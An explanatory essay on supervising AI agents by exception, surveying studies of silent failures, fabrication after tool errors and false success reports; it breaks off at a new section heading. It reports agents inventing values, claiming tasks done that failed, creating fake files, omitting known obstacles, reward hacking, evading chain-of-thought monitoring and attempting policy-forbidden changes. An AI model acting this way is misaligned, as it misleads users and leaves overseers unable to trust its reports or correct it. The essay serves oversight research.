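# Management by Exception When AI Agents Fail Without Raising a Signal

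## What is management by exception, and what does it take for granted?

Under management by exception, a manager leaves a subordinate alone until a report of trouble arrives. The subordinate may be a clerk, an autopilot or a program built on a language model. Engineers developed the idea for factories more than a century ago, and later engineers applied it to process control and aviation. It has always been attractive because it lets one person be responsible for far more work than they could watch.

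Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can be managed this way. A programmer can schedule it to go through the past day's code changes unattended, find a bug, fix it, test the fix and write a short report. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a lesson for new users, suggests simpler jobs, such as cleaning up a data export every week. OpenAI's developers' guide, also called *Automations*, explains that findings go to an inbox and that Codex archives the run itself if there is nothing to report. On most days the inbox is empty and the programmer does other work. Where the organisation's policy allows it, these runs use an approval setting called "never", so Codex does not ask before it acts.

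Codex is working here as an agent, a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. An inbox item that reports a problem is an exception signal, as is any other alarm, halt, error report, question or flag that calls the human in. Under management by exception, the agent acts on its own and the human steps in only after such a signal. Management by consent instead requires the human to approve an action before the agent takes it.

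Aviation had both terms by 1991, when Billings used them in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum. His example of management by consent is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Airline pilots strongly prefer that arrangement, according to the survey *Automation management strategies*. His definition of management by exception differs a little from the one above. The automation flies the whole mission "unless the pilot takes exception", so the pilot has to follow the flight and decide when to step in, whereas the programmer with the inbox isn't following the work and waits to be notified.

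### From Taylor's assistant to Sheridan's ten levels

The classic statement of management by exception is in *Shop Management*, by the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911). Taylor describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who initials every one and believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Under Taylor's "exception principle," the manager should get only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or set standards. An assistant should review these reports first and point out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad.

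Taylor's reports were to cover all the elements of the work, and the manager received them whether or not anything had gone wrong. Even in a week without exceptions, he got a report that somebody had read and found unremarkable. The assistant, rather than the workers, picked out the exceptions, and Taylor's scheme also included a separate inspector among the shop-floor foremen.

Later versions dropped the regular report. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 article by Dekker and Woods on air traffic control, follows the idea from Taylor's day into the study of automation in the 1970s and on to Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation. In his "exception principle" of 1988, Wiener told designers to "leave the managers alone" as long as things went to plan, and to spare them messages about normal conditions. Lower-level managers or computers would flag the exceptions. Dekker and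 Woods remark that the computer conveniently took the place of Taylor's assistant. But without a regular report, managers could no longer tell whether someone had looked and found nothing or there was simply no report.

In Wiener's scheme, a separate party could still do the flagging. An alarm on a pressure vessel, for example, takes no part in running the plant. With a language-model agent, there may be no separate party. OpenAI's guide advises users who set up a recurring task inside a conversation to include in the prompt how Codex should decide whether there is anything important to report. The same model is then both the worker and the assistant who decides what to report. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the general risk "substitution", meaning that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify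 the action.

Letting the worker flag its own problems has some advantages. An agent can draw on its whole run, while an assistant has only a summary. Unlike a pressure alarm, the agent can also describe a difficulty in words. But self-flagging fails when the fault that damaged the work also affects the agent's judgement of it. An agent that has misread an instruction will tend to check its result against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

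How much the human is told depends on how much the designers have handed over to the machine. The engineer Thomas Sheridan listed ten levels of automation, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces in its chapter on automation. The left and middle columns below paraphrase his list, and the right column adds what each level implies about what the human knows.

| Level | What the subordinate does | How the human learns of the action |
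|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does all the work | At first hand |
| 2–4 | Offers every option, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion | The human makes the choice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Beforehand, from the request |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the human vetoes | Beforehand, if the human looks in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Afterwards, every time |
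| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Afterwards, if the human asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Afterwards, if the subordinate tells |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Not from the subordinate |

Management by consent sits at level 5. Management by exception begins where the subordinate no longer has to wait for approval, and from level 7 to level 9 the human is told less and less. At level 7 every action should produce a message, so a missing one is itself a sign that something is wrong. At level 8 the human can still find out what happened, but has to think to ask. At level 9 the subordinate decides what to report, so the human can't tell from silence whether the run went well or failed.

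A modern agent can be at different levels for different kinds of information. Most coding agents log every command, and anyone who opens the log can read what the agent did, so the agent is at level 8 for its actions. But for whether the work went wrong, the programmer with the empty inbox is at level 9.

### Anomaly and exception

Anyone who reports trouble must have some idea of what counts as trouble. Dekker and Woods complain that the literature on supervising machines had blurred the difference between anomalies and exceptions. An anomaly is behaviour in the process itself that departs from the standard or from what people expected. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not handling the situation well, or soon will not be able to. Two aircraft on converging courses are an anomaly, but if one crew has seen the other and is already turning, the controller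 may have no exception to deal with.

The distinction between anomalies and exceptions applies fairly easily to agents. A failing test during a coding run is a routine anomaly, since agents run tests partly to see what fails. It becomes an exception when repeated repairs make no progress, or when the agent rewrites the test so that the broken code passes. A supervisor who asked to hear about every anomaly would be overwhelmed with messages, much as Taylor's manager was. Reporting only exceptions requires someone to judge how well the agent is coping, and in the simplest set-up the agent has to judge itself.

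Designers usually get around this by setting a threshold on something they can measure, such as the distance between two aircraft or, for an agent, the number of failed tool calls. Dekker and Woods do not think a threshold can replace the judgement. They argue that threshold alarms typically come either too early to mean much or so late that the human takes over a situation that is already getting worse.

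Dekker and Woods also object to the idea that a supervisor sits and waits. Standard accounts assumed that people know in advance which deviations to look for, that the evidence is unambiguous, and that it is clear how deeply to intervene. None of these assumptions is likely to hold in hard cases, and research on cooperative work had found that effective supervisors look for information before anyone brings it to them. Dekker and Woods's own simulation with air traffic controllers confirmed how hard it can be to decide to step in. In the steel industry, a 1976 report described supervisors of newly automated plants who could see little of what the process was doing, did not know how their own intervention would interact with the automatic corrections, and frequently let anomalies escalate.

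### Four assumptions

Together, the history and the definitions show what must happen between an error and a useful intervention. The weekly clean-up of a data export is one example.

First, something has to register the error. Suppose the agent drops every row whose date is in an unfamiliar format. Each command finishes normally and the output file opens. Neither the agent nor any tool has recorded a fault, so there is nothing to pass on.

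Once an error is registered, it still has to be reported. A warning about the lost rows may appear in the log but not in the summary. Shi and DiFranzo describe this risk as "compression," in which the user gets a concise result after many steps and the summary can hide when the decisive action took place.

The report also has to reach a human. In *Possible bug*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user of a beta version of Codex automations described runs that started on schedule and then stayed "in progress" indefinitely, while the inbox remained empty. This is one person's account, and such faults are fixable, but to that user a hung run looked the same as a run with nothing to report.

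Last, the report has to arrive while the human can still act on it. OpenAI's guide warns that an automation with full access may change files, run commands and use the network without asking. If the cleaned export has already gone out to customers, an accurate report of the missing rows can do little more than help with the apology. Shi and DiFranzo similarly say that escalation, or handing a problem to a human, can support the incident response after an irreversible action but cannot replace a check beforehand.

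The steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. If *r* is the chance that something registers an error, *s* the chance that a registered error is reported, *h* the chance that a report reaches a human, and *t* the chance that a report that reaches a human arrives in time, then the share of errors that produce a usable signal is *r* × *s* × *h* × *t*. If, for illustration, each were 0.95, the product would be about 0.81, and the supervisor would miss roughly one error in five. A better inbox raises *h* but doesn't help with errors that were never registered.

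A silent failure is one in which at least one of these assumptions does not hold, so no human receives an exception signal they can act on. Errors that the agent notices and fixes along the way do not count, because the task still succeeds. An honest failure, in which the agent reports that it could not do the task or hands it over, does not count either. The most awkward kind of silent failure is false success, in which the agent states that the task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not, so the supervisor receives a reassuring message instead of an exception.

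### How people supervise agents today

None of this would matter much if people still approved each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers evidence of what they do instead. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the interface through which other firms build on its Claude models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings, so new users started out managing by consent.

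Among Claude users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

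That reading is plausible, and it would make the experienced users active supervisors of the kind Dekker and Woods describe. But the company also mentions other explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption shows that a person noticed something. In the other 91% of turns, there may have been nothing to notice, or the person may have missed something, and the study does not distinguish between these cases.

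Claude stops of its own accord too. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration about its own uncertainty, with the caveat that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. The reasons for stopping are more telling than the rate:

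- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague request (13%)
- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

These are mostly questions about how to proceed. In none of the five does the agent appear to admit that finished work is wrong. When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which they could do only because they happened to be looking.

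On the public interface, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. This gives some support to the fourth assumption, but even a reversible action can be undone only if someone finds out in time.

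All these numbers come from a study of only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the data, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying data to check its classifications. The Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly software work, where people can test the output before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approval to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

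The default has since changed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that from 14 August new sessions on most plans start in a mode that screens actions automatically instead of asking the user about them. The code editor Cursor has a similar mode, and by the company's own count only about 7% of chats in it interrupt the user even once. When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the explanation first and can often find another way. Such screens restore a little of the role of Taylor's assistant, since something other than the agent's own judgement picks out the exceptions. But they look for dangerous actions and aren't designed to catch a harmless-looking edit that gets the arithmetic wrong.

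Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agent systems to see, among other things, how clearly they described when and how an agent should call for help. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo considered a handoff meaningful only if the reader could tell what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence that person gets and whether the agent stops. Seven documents described escalation clearly, 43 did so partly, ten were unclear, and three visibly lacked a description. By comparison, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use.

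A single researcher did most of the coding, with no second coder's results for comparison, and the products behind the documents may well have unpublished controls. The counts therefore don't measure how often escalation works in practice. Still, Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run, so the sample should have made the field look better than it is.

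## How can an agent go wrong without raising a signal?

An exception signal can get lost at any point between the error and the human. In the data export, no signal was generated because nothing recorded a fault. Studies published in 2026 describe signals lost later on the path, including cases where an error message was passed on but changed into something else along the way.

### Errors that nothing registers

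An agent learns about the world through tool calls. It sends a request, such as one for an account balance, and gets back a status, which shows whether the call worked, and a payload, which holds the data. An error status already signals the failure, so the agent only has to pass it on. In an unsignalled tool failure, the call returns a success status but no usable result, so the agent has to work out for itself that the call failed.

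Sometimes the returned data gives no clue that a query went wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared four nearly identical queries to one vendor's service. The correct query asked for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and returned 28,417 results. Writing the rank as "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out, so the server had evidently ignored the range. All four responses had status 200, the web's code for success, and no error message. An agent that used the hyphen would receive a well-formed answer to a different query from the one it meant to send.

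Many services report success when a request has failed. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs query a service). Eleven of the APIs answered at least one mistake with a success status and a wrong or incomplete result. Most often, the API ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. An agent can also mistake part of a long list for the whole. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, gives the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records".

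Other payloads do contain a clue, and Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how an agent responds to it. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 invented company systems, including banking, inventory and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that the agent could get only from a tool, and the set-up forced the agent to call that tool. The tool then returned one of eight kinds of failure, and it returned the same one on every retry. A server error and a timeout came with the status "error". The other six kinds came with the status "ok", but the value was redacted, corrupted, outdated, empty or truncated, or the necessary field was missing. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

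For a question about the balance of a bank account, for instance, the tool might return this payload:

`{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`

The agent can reply in four ways. A larger Gemini model sorted the replies into these categories:

| Category | What the agent tells the user |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned something unreadable, so there is no balance to give |
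| Unfaithful refusal | The agent has no access to account balances (untrue, since the tool exists for that purpose) |
| Hedged answer | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or simply: the balance is #Zx!! |

Sethi and colleagues count both fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions within the tool's declared purpose, because a refusal on the others could be truthful. The "deployment" prompt imitated an operator's instructions and told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Under that prompt, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool returned an error status, 45.3% when it returned "ok" with a redacted value, 23.3% with a corrupted value, and 3.5% with a truncated response, where the value was visibly absent.

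A neutral prompt without the instruction about tool output still produced 10.2% dishonest replies, so the prompt was not the only cause. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, the rate was 24.7%. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare a failed retrieval brought the deployment rate below 1%. Only one of 5,111 replies contained hedging, so a supervisor cannot count on a doubtful tone to signal a failure.

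The 45.3% fabrication rate includes replies that repeated the unusable content. A person who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" will notice, but a program that copies the reply into a spreadsheet may not. The 0% comes from 172 replies, so a true rate of one or two in a hundred could easily have produced it. The tools were stubs with fixed responses, and one person checked a sample of 30 of the grading model's labels. These limitations seem unlikely to account for the gap between 0% and 45.3%.

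An error status offers less protection in longer tasks. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases and injected tool failures. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with the agent asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one run, the agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. The rate was still 15.3% when the operating system refused access outright. These tasks could be solved in more than one way, so an agent that met an error could try another method and make a mistake there. Sethi and colleagues' tasks offered no alternative, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

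Newer models still have this problem, at least when nothing in the payload indicates a fault. Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 records whose server sometimes miscounted but still returned status 200. Three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the runs with a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, even though it was the most accurate of the three when the catalogue worked properly.

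### Errors that get lost or rewritten on the way

Even when a program records an error, the record can be lost as other programs pass it along. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this happens. Wu designed and operates a personal-assistant system that has run continuously since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write digests and send them to the user through messaging apps. Over eight weeks that spring, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators stayed green, and sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

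| Class | How the error escapes notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Correct code behaves differently on the machine where it really runs | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An invalid text character crashed the monitoring script itself |
| Mistaken design assumptions | The code relies on something that is not true in practice | 4 | A program read a model's output by line number, and the fields shifted when the model left out a line |
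| Swallowing and dilution | A program drops the error or strips out its cause | 5 | A summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, and announced that everything was in order |
| Chained fabrication | A later step turns the error into plausible content | 4 | Error messages became an industry analysis |
| Omissions and blind spots | Someone skips a step, or the diagnostic tool cannot see | 8 | A new daily job passed its tests, but nobody put it on the schedule |

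An error can lose its useful detail before it reaches a person. On two consecutive evenings the system failed to produce a digest and sent the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota, and the provider's response contained this information. But the first program to receive the response wrapped it in a general 502 error, the next did not read the body of that error, and the third cut the message down to a code and a short phrase. Each of these choices was reasonable on its own. Wu counts the incident as silent because the alert gave the person who received it no hint of what to fix.

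In the case of the industry analysis, the system lost the error by storing it as data. A nightly job collects signals from about 290 notes, passes the notes to a language model, stores the results, and then has a model look for connections among them. One night, a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the receiving program rejected it with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function printed this message to the output stream that carried the data, so the next program stored it as a finding. The store filled up with error messages. The model looking for connections then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to the company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

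There was no such crisis. Wu's explanation is that a story containing error codes is most likely to be about trouble on a platform. The most important fix was a single redirection operator that sends log messages to a separate stream.

Alerts can get mixed up with other text in the same way. In another incident, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model replied that it had received the alert and told the user to give a system program full disk access.

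A signal can also be lost on the last part of its path, from the system to the person. Wu describes an outage of the gateway, the program that relays messages to the user, during which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that was supposed to keep the gateway running wrote a warning to its log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway had come back.

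In another case, the agent accidentally stopped its replies from reaching the user. It saved a note that its task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the surrounding software reserves for its own use. While that file had anything in it, the model answered each message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. The gateway removed the code before delivery, so the user received nothing.

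All of this evidence comes from one system on one Mac. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude also drafted the paper. Wu concedes that others might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The collection excludes errors that raised a signal and failures that nobody has found yet, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all errors stay silent. The number of incidents in each class is therefore weak evidence about other systems. The mechanisms are more convincing, because Wu traces each incident from its trigger to what the user saw and has published the full accounts.

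### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

Engineers of large computer systems knew of a similar problem before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which a component was failing but the monitoring program did not detect the failure. Suppose the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends a regular "heartbeat" still works. The monitor receives the heartbeat and treats the server as healthy, while customers get no service.

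Huang and colleagues call this *differential observability*, meaning that two observers of the same system get different results. They define a gray failure as one that at least one application using the system detects but the system's own observer does not. The observer's position often explains the difference. In some Azure incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitor by a route that bypassed the machines' external network, so recovery did not start until a user complained.

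An agent's run status shows that the process started, called its tools and finished, but not whether the exported file that a customer will open is correct. Wu's incidents fit this pattern, since people reading the output as users found about 70% of them.

The fabricated digest fits the idea of gray failure less well. In a gray failure, somebody experiences the trouble, and their complaint can eventually bring in the engineers. Huang and colleagues don't count a case as a failure when neither the monitor nor the application observes a problem. The job and the text both looked healthy the night the digest went out, so by that definition nothing was wrong. Wu calls a failure *fail-plausible* when the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false. The reader then has no obvious reason to complain. Gray failures also tend to get worse until the monitor detects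 them, as when a program slowly uses up a machine's memory, whereas a false paragraph puts no strain on the machine.

Language generation does not cause all of these failures. The count of 160,884 was plausible and false before any model read it. In one of Wu's four fabrication cases, the call to the model failed, and an ordinary fallback script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had produced it.

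A language model can make almost any input look like finished work. A conventional program that expected findings and received "HTTP Error 400" would probably crash or print the error message, and either would alert somebody. A language model can instead produce output in the right format and tone despite the error, and that output will pass a check that covers only its form.

### Why the report is wrong

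*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. The agent may have lacked the information, because the refund tool returned "ok" without doing anything. It may have been able to look up the booking afterwards but didn't. Or it may have known that the refund had not gone through and announced it anyway. The customer gets the same message in each case, but making the agent more honest would help only in the last.

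An investigator can find out whether the information was missing by reading everything the agent received and asking whether anyone could have spotted the error from it. No one could have for the query that returned 160,884. An experiment can also change the agent's incentives but not its information. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. When the system denied permission, fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% of runs, because the agent could see an error message. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an instruction to be honest cannot help an agent that believes its data are complete.

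When an agent has failed to check its work, making it check can reveal the error. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) gives an example from computer-aided design. Agents that worked in a single pass declared the job done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When agents had to measure the result before claiming success, silent failures fell to five. The share of successful designs also rose from 64.1% to 77.6%, so some of the improvement came from better work, not just more accurate reports.

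Kaynar and colleagues found that agents rarely checked the data either. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. They call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. Models evidently do some checking while they reason. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all kinds of fault.

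Lacking information and failing to check overlap, because an agent can often obtain the missing information with extra work. In Dip and colleagues' catalogue, the records that meet a condition and the records that don't must add up to the total, so two extra queries can expose a miscount. When the GPT-5.6 models were told to run this test themselves, they gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulty runs. But on a catalogue that worked properly, their correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they now refused to answer most of the time. An agent that doubts every result is little more useful to a supervisor than one that never questions its results.

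Misreporting is the hardest to establish, since it takes evidence that the agent had registered the problem. One way to get that evidence is to tell the agent about the problem. Dip and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models, using software that attached a warning to counts that failed the test. The agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, but 60% of the wrong answers didn't mention the warning to the user.

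Wrong answers after a warning may not be deception either. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut them from 70.1% to 18.2%, which suggests that many agents had treated a number as required. The effect varied widely, and one model still gave wrong answers 59% of the time under the same instruction.

An agent's own actions can be stronger evidence that it had the information to report a problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents with broken tools and requests they could only partly fulfil, such as downloading an unavailable file. Agents frequently guessed, simulated results or switched to another source without saying so, and several models created a fake file locally. An agent that writes a file has that action in its own record, so if it then presents the file as a download, a lack of information is unlikely to explain the false report.

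Another method is to ask for the model's belief separately and compare it with what the model tells the user. The MASK test uses this method to check whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt pushes it to (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). Agents often fail without such pressure, so a good MASK result gives a supervisor only part of what they need to know.

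A test in Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to ordinary work. The model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement by Anthropic's own measurement, but the test covers only problems that are plain to see in the session. A model that summarises those honestly may still miss a miscount that left no trace.

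Progress has not been steady at OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Because the obstacles were known, ignorance does not explain the omissions. In September 2026 OpenAI had already disclosed six cases of models that hid mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). All six came from training or evaluation within the previous half-year, according to the Swedish news report *Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026). They show that such behaviour occurs in recent models, but not how often it occurs in everyday use.

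A model can also do well on one kind of honesty and less well on another. The AI security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score without doing the actual task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models that had become more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports. An agent can attempt a task without reward hacking and still write an incomplete account of it.

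Investigators often read a model's chain of thought to learn what it had noticed. If the trace mentions a failed test and the model then reports that the tests passed, that is good evidence of misreporting, but a trace that mentions no problem is much weaker evidence that the model did not misreport. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had added a similar caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

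## How often do agents report success on tasks they have failed?

Published rates of false success range from about 2% to about 90%. Agents differ a good deal, but so do the denominators. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and fails 100 of them. In 40 of the failures it tells the user that the job is done, in the other 60 it admits that something went wrong, and it correctly claims success on the remaining 900. The same 40 false successes can then appear as three different percentages:

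- 40% of failures (40 of 100)
- 4% of all runs (40 of 1,000)
- 4.3% of all claims of completion (40 of 940)

The share of failures that an agent reports as successes measures how it behaves once it has failed. The share of all runs that end in a false report of success also depends on how often the agent fails, so an agent can lower it by failing less often, without reporting its failures any more honestly. The share of success reports that are false matters most to someone who has just read that a task is done.

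All three require a way to find failures that does not depend on the agent. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, shows how thorough that search may have to be. A user asked an agent to switch off an automatic email reply. The agent chose the right account, called the right tool, got no error and reported success, quoting the saved value and the time of the update as evidence. But it had saved the setting as text instead of a true-or-false value, and software treats any non-empty text as "true", so the auto-reply stayed on. Only a state check, which tests the system the agent was supposed to change instead of relying on the agent's report, could reveal this. The check also had to look at the type of the stored value.

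### Simulated customer service

The most detailed count is in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado. Advani used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. He collected 9,876 runs by eight models, most of them from late 2025, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs and falsely reported success in 616 of them, which is 35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false.

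| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 6.2% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of domains. Telecom accounted for two-fifths of the runs but almost none of the false successes. The 10% figure is therefore more relevant than the 6.2% figure to a company whose agent handles bookings or returns.

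Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot", a transfer to a human or "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. He labelled messages with both kinds, or neither, as ambiguous. He then checked 200 labels by hand, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and agreed with 91.5%. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, he judged the message ambiguous.

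That is good agreement for such a simple method, but the check left out the 361 cases already labelled ambiguous. If all of those were false successes, the share of failures would rise from 36% to 56%. The phrases also don't show which part of the task failed. An agent that correctly reports a cancellation but overlooks the refund leaves the customer with a false impression, but it would get the same label as one that invented the cancellation.

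The rate of false success reports varied across models by far more than the labelling error could explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The rate was about 30% to 35% for the two Anthropic models, and about 40% to 50% for GLM-5 and Google's Gemini models.

The model with the worst rate was trained specifically to reason at length. Advani read its reasoning and found that the model explained why the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had. This is only one model on one benchmark, and chain of thought reduced fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, so more reasoning evidently does not have the same effect in every model.

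### Why telecom was different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, which include troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. If the agent wrongly says that the phone is working again, it may learn of the error immediately from the customer and have to keep trying or admit that it failed.

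Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain with this arrangement, and it produced just 15 false successes. It also differs from the other two domains in more than who has access to the system. For example, agents failed 11% of the telecom tasks, compared with 22% in the other two. The explanation does fit what happened when the design agents in the previous section had to measure their work before claiming success. If it is right, an independent party with access to the result can prevent many false claims.

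The search phrases may also have suited some domains better than others. Several mention refunds, reservations and orders, so a telecom agent could have made a false claim in words the search did not cover. But this can't account for the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous case were a false success, the share would be 21% in telecom, 62% in airline and 71% in retail. To test properly whether the customer's access explains the gap, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without it.

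### Forbidden changes that go through

Some agents make a change that the rules forbid and then report it accurately. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using tau2-bench's airline tasks. In these tasks, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation. A written policy sets out when the fare, timing or insurance allows a cancellation, and the agent has to apply it on its own. If the agent wrongly decides that a cancellation is allowed, the tool cancels the reservation and returns no error.

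The main model in the study was GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, which succeeded in only 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of its failures, or over half of all its runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had raised an error. A run could count toward the 78% even if the agent told the customer that it was giving up, so the figure does not measure false claims of success and cannot be compared directly with Advani's 45% for the same domain.

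Reddy and colleagues then added four fixed rules that compared each proposed change with the database and blocked the forbidden ones. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one rule, which checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. That rule was right all 161 times it was triggered, whereas another was right only 5% of the time.

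GPT-5.2, a newer model, still tried to make forbidden changes. The rules blocked at least one such change in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues ran this experiment only once and call the result suggestive. GPT-5.2 also had the lowest share of false successes in Advani's count, so a model that seldom falsely claims success may still try to break the rules quite often.

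### Browsers, desktops and code

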